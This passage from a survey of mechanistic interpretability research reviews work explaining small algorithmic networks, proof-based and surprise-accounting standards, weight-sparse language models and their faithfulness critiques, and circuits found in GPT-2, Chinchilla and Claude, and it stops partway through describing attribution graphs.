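Researchers also found that similar networks can learn a different algorithm, which *The Clock and the Pizza* calls the pizza. The network averages the two numbers' points on the circle. The average of 8 and 6 points towards 7, and doubling that angle gives 14, which is two o'clock. The average of 8 and 2 is the centre of the clock, which has no direction, so the method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Networks often run several imperfect copies of this algorithm at once.

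Yip and colleagues worked out how the neurons in a pizza network double an angle. Each neuron has its own preferred angle, set by a phase φ, and passes on its response with the phase doubled. If there were infinitely many neurons with evenly spread phases, their sum would be an integral with a known value:

∫ ReLU[cos(½*w*(*a*+*b*) + φ)] cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the integral runs over a full circle. Each real neuron contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under this curve. Yip and colleagues also found weaker signals at twice the main frequency, which help where the pizza method fails. The original account of this very simple network, and the first attempts to extend it, had therefore missed some of its structure.

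### Explanations turned into proofs

Turning an explanation into a mathematical proof is a stricter test than substitution. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation to prove that a network is right on at least a certain percentage of all inputs. They score the proof by its length, measured in the operations a computer needs to carry it out, and by how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy.

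Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy and requires no understanding, but it is the longest proof. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work but is useless. A good explanation makes it possible to guarantee a high minimum accuracy with a short proof, because it allows a computer to check many inputs at once. The proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation doesn't cover, so a false explanation can lead to a low guaranteed minimum, but the accuracy will never be below it.

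Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 16.8 million possible inputs, and the networks were right on 99.92% of them on average. The explanation is short. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give the number one below, and copies whatever it attends to. They wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation, including these four:

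| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also group together numbers well below the largest | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also reduce two parts of the network to their main pattern | 2 million | 61.0% | 8,000 |

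The second strategy is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The guarantee falls quickly for later strategies. It also depends on how the explanation is used. An early version of the third strategy guaranteed only 34.9%, because it took the worst case for each of two components separately even though both depended on the same number. Correcting this doubled the guarantee at about the same length.

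Gross and colleagues also found that the guarantee was higher for networks that fitted the simplified description more closely, even when the proofs were of similar length. This suggests that the method measures faithfulness as well as brevity. The last column, which counts the numbers somebody would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour in full, is less encouraging. Although the algorithm takes one sentence to describe, it hardly reduces that count below the network's 8,320 weights, partly because the researchers never found a shorter description of how the head copies numbers.

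Their main obstacle was small, unstructured errors. The network's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and in the product one pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. Replacing the whole product with that pattern does little harm. But a proof that simplifies each matrix separately has to allow for all the resulting errors combining in the worst possible way, which makes its bound on the total error orders of magnitude too large. For example, 10,000 errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 100, but a proof has to allow for a total of 10,000.

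Multiplying out the matrices would show that the errors are harmless, but a short proof is meant to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up across layers. If so, a large model could have a short description that is nearly right but no short proof that the description is nearly right. They suggest settling for arguments about what typically happens.

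The same problem limited what Yip and colleagues could prove about modular addition. They could bound the relative error of the integral estimate without running the MLP on every input, but the upper bound is 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, while the actual error is 3% to 5%. They attribute the gap to an incomplete understanding of how the rectangles' errors cancel.

Proofs have also revealed weaknesses in explanations that looked adequate. *A Toy Model of Universality* studied networks that combine two shuffles of a set of objects into one, and concluded that the networks represent each shuffle as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues later described a different algorithm in the same kind of network, based on sorting shuffles into classes. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure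 that both accounts had missed. They then trained 100 networks on shuffles of five objects and turned explanations into proofs.

The account based on classes could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. The new account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it takes to run every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and Wu and colleagues found that many of these worked differently from the description. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' ablation tests on a network where the account based on classes could not be true, and got similar results. A high guarantee is strong evidence that an explanation is right, but a low one is weaker evidence against it, because researchers may have turned a good explanation into a poor proof.

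### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that also funded the work of Gross and colleagues, released *AlgZoo* in January 2026 as a set of test cases for ambitious interpretability. It contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, grouped into four families, one for each task. ARC has spent the most time on the family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a short list of activations by the same rule at every step.

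ARC treats an explanation as a way to estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights instead of running it on sample inputs. The estimate doesn't have to be guaranteed, so it can avoid the worst-case assumptions that weaken proofs. ARC judges the estimate in two ways.

One is to compare it with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. This is a hard test because sampling is very efficient. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 random inputs are typically enough to measure the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

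The other, which ARC calls surprise accounting, is its standard for full understanding. It adds up, in bits, the improbability of each fact about the weights that the explanation relies on and any remaining surprise at the network's true accuracy. The total should be no larger than the number of bits of optimization that training used to select the network, a quantity that Greenblatt's standard for large models also uses.

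| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | ARC's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly understood |

The smallest of these networks compares two numbers, and its answer depends on the sign of a single quantity. The pairs of inputs fall into six regions, and in each region that quantity is a weighted difference between the two numbers. In four regions, checking which weight is larger is enough to show that the answer is always right. In the other two, the weights are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network errs only when the two numbers are almost the same, which gives the error rate of 1 in 13,000. The checks add up to about 40 bits of surprise: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons, and 22 for the two near-equalities.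 ARC thinks training plausibly needed about that many bits.

Going through the regions one by one stops working as networks get deeper, because the number of regions grows exponentially. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries between the neurons to reduce the work, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

Neither approach was enough for the 432-parameter network. ARC identified what five of its 16 neurons do. For example, one tracks the largest of the numbers before the most recent one, and another measures how far the most recent number exceeds it. Others track the largest number so far, leaving out one recent position. If that position holds the largest number, the result is the second-largest. ARC extended this idea in a hand-built 22-neuron network that is right 99% of the time.

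But the researchers couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to the hand-built ones. Most of the remaining 11 neurons are densely connected, and the errors in the approximate descriptions grow as the neurons get more complicated. ARC would consider matching random sampling on this network, or on most of the other larger ones, a major research breakthrough, and has set the 432-parameter network as an open challenge.

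Readers have since made some progress in the comments under *AlgZoo*. One reported that switching off almost any neuron badly damages the network's accuracy, and that the network is always right if every input except the two largest is set to zero. This reader described the activations as following a spiral whose angle encodes a position, with a smaller correction that separates the largest number from the second-largest. Another commenter asked for an estimate of the accuracy that deduced the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The first reader replied with further analysis, but wasn't sure it met this requirement.

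Researchers can describe a modular-addition network with 226,000 weights better than a network with 432 weights trained on a different task, partly because ARC's standard is much stricter. Nanda and colleagues left 79 neurons out of their formulas and still passed their tests. Another reason is that every number plays the same role in modular addition, so one formula covers them all.

This makes it hard to use tiny networks to predict how much effort explaining a language model would take. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, and ARC's detailed results cover three networks, one of which is unexplained. None of these networks had to learn the many rare facts and skills found in natural text. A very small network may also be unusually hard to explain for its size, because it has no spare neurons.

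ARC argues that language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so fully understanding these small networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. That seems right as a test of methods, although a language model might find the second-largest number in a quite different way. ARC is looking for an algorithm that produces the estimates, and doesn't expect people to do this work by hand. It says that "interpretability" may not be the right word for the result. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues concluded that larger models would probably need automated analysis, because explaining how a small model did modular addition had taken so much manual work.

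### Several explanations for one network

A single network may have many complete explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to list and test every candidate circuit. The tasks were simple logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. One network that computed XOR perfectly had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

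Méloux and colleagues tried both of the usual ways to explain a network's behaviour. The first starts with a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then works out what its parts compute. Many different circuits reproduced XOR without error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. The second starts with an algorithm, such as computing XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and looks for neurons that carry out its steps. To test a candidate, researchers change an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and check whether the outputs still agree. The team tried only two algorithms on the XOR network, and each passed this test perfectly in several different places.

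The circuits that Makou and colleagues found for copying a token also differed from each other, but they may have been subsets of the same redundant machinery. Méloux and colleagues looked specifically for explanations that conflict, either by giving different algorithms for the same behaviour or by placing the same algorithm in different neurons. A perfect score on these tests therefore doesn't show that an explanation is right. However, XOR has only four possible inputs, so the tests have few chances to tell explanations apart.

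Some conflicts between explanations may arise because the explanations are incomplete. Two teams had described different algorithms for the networks that combine shuffles, and Wu and colleagues resolved the disagreement by finding structure that explained both sets of observations. Méloux and colleagues discuss another response, which is to accept any explanation that lets people predict or control the network, though they also consider stricter criteria. Proof length and surprise accounting could both serve as tie-breakers, since they favour simpler explanations that account for more of a network's behaviour.

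### A network that plans

All of these tasks have short answers that a few lines of code could compute. By contrast, Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, requires planning because a wrong push can be impossible to undo. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by trial and error. They found a representation of its plan that predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead and affects what it does. The network sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it extra steps of computation before it commits to a move.

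*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of how the network builds this plan. The network's activations form a stack of grids laid over the puzzle, and some of these grids, called path channels, each represent one direction. A high value on a square in the "right" channel means a box on that square will be pushed right. The weights between these channels encode how each move changes a box's position, so the network can use one planned push to compute where the next one starts. It extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

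If a path runs into an obstacle, negative values appear there and spread back along the path. They erase its last few steps, and another route can then replace it. Programmers would call this backtracking, although nobody coded it into the network.

The 2025 paper describes its reverse-engineering as partial, and Sokoban has too many possible levels to check the account against all of them. A researcher who knows where the network stores its plans and how it extends them still can't calculate from that what share of levels it will solve, which is the kind of figure that Gross and colleagues or ARC would want an explanation to produce. Still, Taufeeque and colleagues could describe much of the planning process in terms of paths and obstacles, whereas researchers have not agreed on a description of 11 neurons in a network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers.

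## Language models trained with few connections

Gao and colleagues trained their weight-sparse models with readability as a goal, unlike the single-task networks that researchers have tried to explain completely. They reasoned that a model whose neurons have few connections cannot easily spread one concept over many neurons, so its circuits should be small. Each neuron in their models connects to a few dozen others, according to OpenAI, whereas a neuron in an ordinary model connects to thousands.

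These language models are narrow. They were trained on up to 35 billion tokens of Python code written by two versions of GPT-4, of which 10 billion were deliberately simple and repetitive. Most of the models have 8 layers and 2,048 residual channels, and process at most 256 tokens at a time.

### How the training removes connections

Training starts with a dense model. After every weight update, the procedure keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The fraction kept is the same for every matrix and shrinks steadily over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough to displace another.

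Gao and colleagues also limited activations, so that at most points in the network only a quarter can be nonzero at once. Each neuron keeps at least four nonzero values, which makes it less likely to stop working. The models also have one dense component, a table of which token tends to follow which. The table is easy to understand, and the sparse weights don't have to store the same information.

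### How the researchers found circuits

They wrote 20 two-choice tasks in Python. In one, the model has to choose whether to open a file for reading or writing, based on the file's name. In another, it has to continue a line with "in" if the line starts a "for" loop and with a colon if it starts a "while" loop.

To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node *i* an adjustable number τᵢ that works as a switch. If τᵢ is positive, the node behaves normally, and otherwise it stays frozen at its average. A search then adjusts all the switches together to minimise

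task loss + λ × (number of nodes left on)

where λ sets how much each extra node costs. A switch that jumps from off to on gives the search no slope to follow, so the search uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. Afterwards the researchers pick the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches the target loss of 0.15. The search is sensitive to its settings, so they ran it 256 times for each combination of model and task.

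The switches act on nodes, but the main measure of a circuit's size is the number of edges left between them. The paper reports the geometric mean over the 20 tasks, which gives less influence to the largest circuits. (Two circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges have an ordinary mean of 505 and a geometric mean of 100.)

By this measure, circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted Python equally well. The gap was similar whatever task loss the researchers set as the target. When they switched off only the nodes in a circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

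### A circuit for closing a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote has to close with one, and the same goes for single quotes. The circuit for choosing the right closing quote has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full. It works as follows:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds positively to an opening quote of either kind. Another responds positively to a double quote and negatively to a single one.
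2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the output of the first of these neurons as its key. The query at the final token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the place where the string opened and ignores everything in between.
3. The head's value at that place is the output of the other neuron. The head copies it to the final token, where its sign determines which closing quote the model predicts.

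Gao and colleagues also looked at what these nodes do on the rest of the training text. Some kept exactly the same meaning everywhere, but others did not.

### A circuit that counts brackets badly

In another task, the model predicts whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The token for an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, and a head in layer 2 combines them into a single value that is high at every opening bracket. This head attends about equally to every token, so its output is the average of that value over all the text so far. A head in layer 4 compares the average with a threshold, and the model predicts two closing brackets if the average is above it.

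The circuit therefore measures how densely opening brackets occur, which is only a rough guide to how deeply a list is nested. As an invented example, suppose the value is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, and the model closes it correctly. If the same list grows to 40 tokens with no more opening brackets, the average drops to 0.05, and the model closes it with one bracket too few. A flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens has an average of 0.1, which is correctly below the threshold. But adding a two-token comment above it that contains a stray opening bracket raises the average to 0.17, and the model closes the list with one bracket too many.

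Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of failure from the circuit, and both occurred. The long lists caused errors in the pruned circuit, the full model and dense models of similar ability. This is some evidence that dense models also average over brackets, but it isn't conclusive. Long lists could cause errors in dense models for other reasons, and the researchers didn't work out how those models do the task.

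The researchers edited this circuit by hand to get a neat description of it. A head in layer 3 mostly repeats and amplifies the result from layer 2, so they deleted its contribution and scaled up the layer 2 signal to compensate. They first checked that the head's contribution was redundant. Zeroing it raised the loss on ordinary training text by 0.004 per token, while replacing it with a multiple of the layer 2 signal raised the loss by only 0.0007. They warn that freely rescaling nodes like this could hide superposition.

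### Tracing a circuit without knowing the task

The third circuit they interpreted tracks the type of a variable. The code sets a variable called "current" to either a set or a string, and the model later has to continue with an operation that suits that type. A head in layer 4 copies the variable's name onto the token that gives its type. When the name comes up again, a head in layer 6 uses it to find that token and copies the type from there.

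All three explanations started from a chosen task. Gao and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually label a model's nodes and then read circuits directly from the edges, without first choosing a task. They would then have to read all 41 edges around the string circuit, not just the 9 that the task uses. The paper gives similar counts for the other two circuits.

| Task | Components | Edges to the rest of the network | Prospects without task data, according to the paper |
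|---|---|---|---|
| Close a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 (9 used) | Optimistic |
| Track a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 | May be difficult |
| Close a list | 6 channels | 283 | Likely to be difficult |
| The parts of the list circuit left out of its description | 11 attention channels, 48 neurons | 1,217 more | Likely to be difficult |

The list circuit has about 1,500 of these edges, 37 times as many as the string circuit, although a programmer would consider both tasks trivial. The number of edges grows faster than the number of components in the explanation. The string circuit has about 10 edges per component, the variable circuit has 14, and the six main channels of the list circuit have 47 each.

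Three circuits are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers picked these because they looked simple. They are also less sure of the harder circuits. They are "confident" about the string circuit and "reasonably confident" about the list circuit, while for the variable circuit they describe what they "believe" the model does.

### What happens as the models grow

Gao and colleagues varied the total number of weights in a model and the number that were nonzero. With the total fixed, fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but made the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made circuits smaller and improved its predictions.

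Making a model wider helps because the same number of connections can be arranged in more ways. Specifying which weights are nonzero takes roughly *L*₀ log₂ *N* bits, where *L*₀ is the number of nonzero weights and *N* is the total number of weights, so doubling *N* adds about one bit per nonzero weight. With *L*₀ fixed, a wider model also has fewer nonzero weights per neuron, which makes each neuron easier to understand.

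This is the paper's most encouraging result for scaling the method, because it means a more capable model doesn't need larger circuits for the same simple task. But the researchers had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models interpretable. They reported the same difficulty in the version they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, and Barez and colleagues still describe it as an open problem in their survey.

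Two less prominent results also suggest that scaling won't be straightforward. Training on more text improved the models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger. So a model that learns more, at the same size, tends to become harder to interpret even on simple tasks. (The researchers tested this only around the amount of training they were already using.)

Gao and colleagues also tested how much information nodes carry, by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of two values and measuring how much performance on the task fell. A node that is either on or off needs only a description of when it is on, while a node whose strength matters needs an explanation of its strength as well. Many circuits still worked with two-valued nodes, and wider models generally lost less performance. Models with more nonzero weights also lost less, but their circuits are larger. The data are very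 noisy, but if the pattern is real, there is a limit to how far extra sparsity makes a model simpler overall.

### Why these models are so expensive

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in both training and use, as a dense model of similar ability. Most of its weights are zeros. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 50 million nonzero weights has 50 billion weights in all. Current hardware gains little from the zeros because graphics processors get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and the nonzero weights are scattered. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits that multiply blocks can do about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion.

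Some of this inefficiency comes from the current training method, which the researchers think they can improve. For example, many neurons still stop working during training. But they argue that even purpose-built chips could not make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones, because the wiring to send each weight to its own destination takes up space. They conclude that nobody will be able to use this method to train an interpretable model at the frontier, or to interpret an existing frontier model in full.

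In a forum post about the work, they set the more modest goal of training a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. They hope the patterns in its circuits would recur in larger dense models, so researchers would know what to look for. They also suggest explaining a model only on a narrow set of important inputs, such as those that involve deception.

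Explaining each of the three circuits also took a researcher about a day, even after the automated search had reduced it to a small size. The paper reports measurements of the circuits for the other 17 tasks, but no explanations of this kind. OpenAI says large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

Sparse training also did not give every concept its own node. Concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, especially in the harder tasks, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues offer two explanations but don't have evidence to decide between them. A little superposition among small groups of nodes may be useful to a model, in which case it will persist at any size. Or the models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels while a typical sparse autoencoder has millions of features.

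### Bridges to ordinary models

One way around this problem is to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a fixed dense one, with "bridges" between them before every attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that translates them back.

The training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards hybrid runs that start in one model and finish in the other. For a switch from dense to sparse at block *i*, the penalty is

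KL(*y*, *S*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ(*h*ᵢ)))

where *h*ᵢ is the dense model's activation, *f*ᵢ is the encoder, *S*ᵢ is the rest of the sparse model from that block onwards, and *y* is the dense model's own prediction. KL measures how far the two predictions differ. A matching penalty covers switches from sparse to dense. Runs that switch back and forth several times would be a stronger test, but there are too many combinations to train on all of them.

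The researchers tested the bridges on two tasks, using models with four layers. In the first, they gave the models a string that opened with a double quote. They changed one channel in the sparse model to the value it would have had for a single quote, and used the bridge to translate this change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In the second task, the model should write a colon after "while True" and a new line after "return True". The researchers changed a channel that marks lines needing a colon. This made the dense model more likely to write a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker than in the first task.

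These tests show that a readable part of the sparse model corresponds to a direction in the dense model that affects the same choice. They don't show that the dense model reaches its answer by the same steps, and the researchers picked the channel by hand in each case. The two kinds of model also predict the same tokens poorly, and the match is about as close as between two dense models trained from different random starting weights. This is a more general sign that they are similar, but models can make the same mistakes without sharing a mechanism.

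### Do the circuits match the models?

The most detailed independent test comes from Jacob Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. He trained sparse models of several sizes and a dense model for comparison on SimpleStories, a collection of short, simple stories. (One sparse-and-dense pair, with about 98% of the sparse model's weights at zero, later served as test material for Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, who used AI to label single weights.)

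Drori tested the models on choosing a pronoun that fits a name, choosing one that fits the first of two names, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. He measured circuit size by the number of nodes. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the question-mark task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a narrower margin. The circuits also looked interpretable.

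He then found several signs that the circuits were not faithful. One was that the search could find a circuit for a nonsensical task, in which the model must write "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. This circuit needed about 30 nodes to exceed 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for a similar loss on the real pronoun task. The model had presumably never learned this rule, so the search had assembled the behaviour from parts that serve other purposes.

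Pruned circuits for real tasks also sometimes worked differently from the full model. In one pronoun circuit, the full model's attention head attends to the name, but the pruned version attends equally to every token. The pruned head still works because its only remaining value channels respond to names and almost nothing else. The circuit therefore omits the step where the model finds the name. In another case, a node distinguishes questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.

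The test with two names shows how this can mislead. In a sentence like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned the model using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. These rules disagree when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 in those sentences, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used only the second rule, and gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders were the same.

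Gao and colleagues argue that deleting nodes by freezing them at their average is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. That may be true when the nodes are chosen at random, but here the search chooses them. A commenter on Drori's post, who works on a different way of splitting up models, explained that in a large network the search can pick deletions whose harmful effects happen to cancel. The commenter recommends deleting nodes at random, or letting an adversary choose the deletions, so that a circuit can't depend on one favourable combination of deletions.

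Drori's results don't apply directly to the circuits for Python, because he set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average value. He chose zero because it usually gave much smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, even the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. He concludes that the search method is flawed and takes no position on whether sparse training is a good idea. The Python circuits also have some separate support, because the bracket circuit correctly predicted mistakes that the full model makes.

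Part of the problem is normalisation, the repeated rescaling of a language model's activations to a standard size. When the search removes most of the nodes, this rescaling amplifies the ones that remain. Drori prevented this by fixing the scale at its value in the full model, and the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in his larger model but worse in a smaller one. He leaves open whether sparse models keep their advantage under a more faithful search.

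Measuring circuit size in edges also matters. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image models, then retrained them to recover accuracy. The pruned models' circuits contained about 3 or 9 times fewer weights than the original model's, but only because the whole model had fewer weights. When Zhang counted nodes instead and controlled for normalisation, the circuits were slightly larger than before. Gao and colleagues remove weights throughout training, which gives a model more opportunity to reorganise, and Drori found smaller circuits on most of his tasks even when counting nodes. Still, some of the 16-fold difference could arise because a sparse model has fewer edges between any given set of nodes.

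*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that the sparse Python models OpenAI released, like dense models, use different circuits for different templates of the same task. If that holds generally, a circuit found for a task may cover only one way of wording it, and a full explanation could need more than one circuit per task.

### Cheaper routes to sparse circuits

Several groups have tried to get the benefits of sparsity without training a weight-sparse model from scratch. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a trained dense model and approximates each weight matrix *W* as a product *AB* of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others, so researchers can switch it off like a neuron.

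They did this for all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and then adjusted the nonzero values to correct the accumulated errors. The resulting factorised model had a loss of 3.44. A model they trained to be sparse from the start, with the same 26.8 million nonzero weights, had a loss of 3.45 but needed 140 times as much text, not counting the text used to train GPT-2 itself. Removing the circuits they found in the factorised model hurt performance on all four tasks they tested. In the sparse-trained model, removing the circuits did no harm or even helped on two of the four.

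This is only weak evidence against Gao and colleagues' method, because Yan and colleagues trained the comparison model themselves and left out the limit on activations. The model was also not very sparse, with about a third as many nonzero weights as GPT-2 Small's own matrices. Yan and colleagues also applied the factorisation to a 27-billion-parameter model, but replaced only one of its matrices.

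Other researchers make different parts of the model sparse. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, retrained models of up to 7 billion parameters to use about 0.4% of their attention connections, without making their predictions worse. This simplifies how information moves between tokens, but leaves the weights dense. *Sparse Transformer* instead limits activity, so that only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block can be active on a token. It examined 15 further predictions, and for 14 of them a circuit of at most 50 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's probability. The median was 12 neurons. But each neuron reads from and writes to 256 channels, so 12 neurons contain about 6,000 weights, before counting any attention heads, compared with nine weights in the string circuit.

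None of this work from 2026 explains a more complex behaviour than the original study did. Drori's tasks involve pronouns and question marks, Yan and colleagues' include choosing a pronoun and completing a date range with a later year, and *Sparse Transformer* explains single words in children's stories. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) extends weight-sparse training to reinforcement learning, but uses small models and a single family of tasks. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) released a public viewer for the neurons of OpenAI's Python model and warned that the work was not yet fully validated. Tracking a variable's type is still about the hardest behaviour anyone has traced in a weight-sparse language model. It takes two attention steps, and Gao and colleagues explained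 it only in part.

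## Circuits found in ordinary language models, from GPT-2 to Claude

Researchers studying an ordinary, dense language model have to work with whatever structure training produced. They have found circuits in many models, from GPT-2 to Claude, and nearly all of them explain how a model chooses a single word or letter. The models studied are far larger than in 2022, but the behaviours explained are not much more complex. The nodes in these circuits have become smaller, going from whole attention heads to features and neurons.

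### Circuits made of attention heads

The best-known early example comes from GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", the indirect object. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues explained this prediction with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others carry this information to the final token, where it stops a last group of heads from attending to "John". Those heads attend to "Mary" instead and copy the name to the output.

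With the other heads fixed at average values, the circuit kept about 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". The researchers left the MLP blocks out of the circuit but did not ablate them, so the 87% includes whatever those blocks contribute. They also found backup heads, which start copying the name when the heads that normally do it are switched off. Ablating one head at a time can therefore make an important head look unimportant.

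Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried similar tools on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions. Chinchilla picked the right letter 68% of the time on a standard exam-style benchmark, while a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The smaller model scored 32% when the researchers tested it on the text of the answers instead of the letters, so it seems to have had some of the knowledge but not the ability to turn an answer into a letter. The study set out to explain that ability in Chinchilla.

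Apart from a rescaling, Chinchilla's output is a sum of contributions from its 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP blocks, so the researchers could calculate how much each one directly favours the right letter. 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks accounted for 80% of the total contribution in its favour. When the researchers copied the activations of all 45 from a run on one question into a run on another, the model mostly switched to the letter that was right for the first question.

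They also worked out roughly how the circuit works. One group of heads gathers information from the text of the right answer and brings it to the final token. "Correct letter" heads use this information to attend to the matching letter and copy it to the output.

The tools therefore scaled, in the sense that they found a short list of components in a very large model. But the circuit covers only the last steps of the computation, and the study did not address how Chinchilla determines which answer is right. The nodes are also large, with the 32 heads alone containing more weights than all of GPT-2 small.

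Describing what the heads compute was harder. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the queries and keys of each correct letter head from 128 numbers to three, without making the model worse at ordinary questions. They guessed that the three numbers encode a position in a list, such as "second item". If so, the compressed heads should still work when the list has different labels. Changing the punctuation between the answers made little difference, but with random capital letters in place of A, B, C and D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads seem to rely partly on list position and partly on something specific to the usual four letters.

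The researchers summarised a "correct letter" head in a few lines of pseudocode, but warned that its variable names are right only to a first approximation. The pseudocode doesn't show what the head would do if the answers were labelled 1, 2, C and D. If the researchers had tested only ordinary questions, the explanation would have looked complete.

### Circuits made of features

An attention head takes part in many unrelated behaviours, so several groups turned to the features that sparse autoencoders find. Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits, in which each node is one feature at one token. One behaviour they tested was subject–verb agreement, such as continuing "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" instead of "do".

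Ablating every feature separately would take too long, so the method estimates each feature's effect from slopes. If *v* is the feature's activation on the original sentence and *v*′ is its activation on a version with "athletes", then

estimated effect = (*v* − *v*′) × average slope

where the slope is how fast the model's preference for "does" changes as the activation moves from *v*′ to *v*. The circuit consists of the features with the largest estimated effects.

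Such circuits can get large for reasons that have little to do with the behaviour. Researchers train a separate autoencoder for each place in the model, so a concept that persists through ten layers can appear as ten different features. Each feature counts again at every token where it matters. Autoencoders also never reproduce activations exactly, so the circuit includes nodes for the leftover error, which nobody can interpret.

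Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, dealt with some of this repetition. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, and they applied their method to a small research model with 18 layers and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The result is an attribution graph for a single response. They build one as follows:

1. They train a replacement for the model's MLP blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
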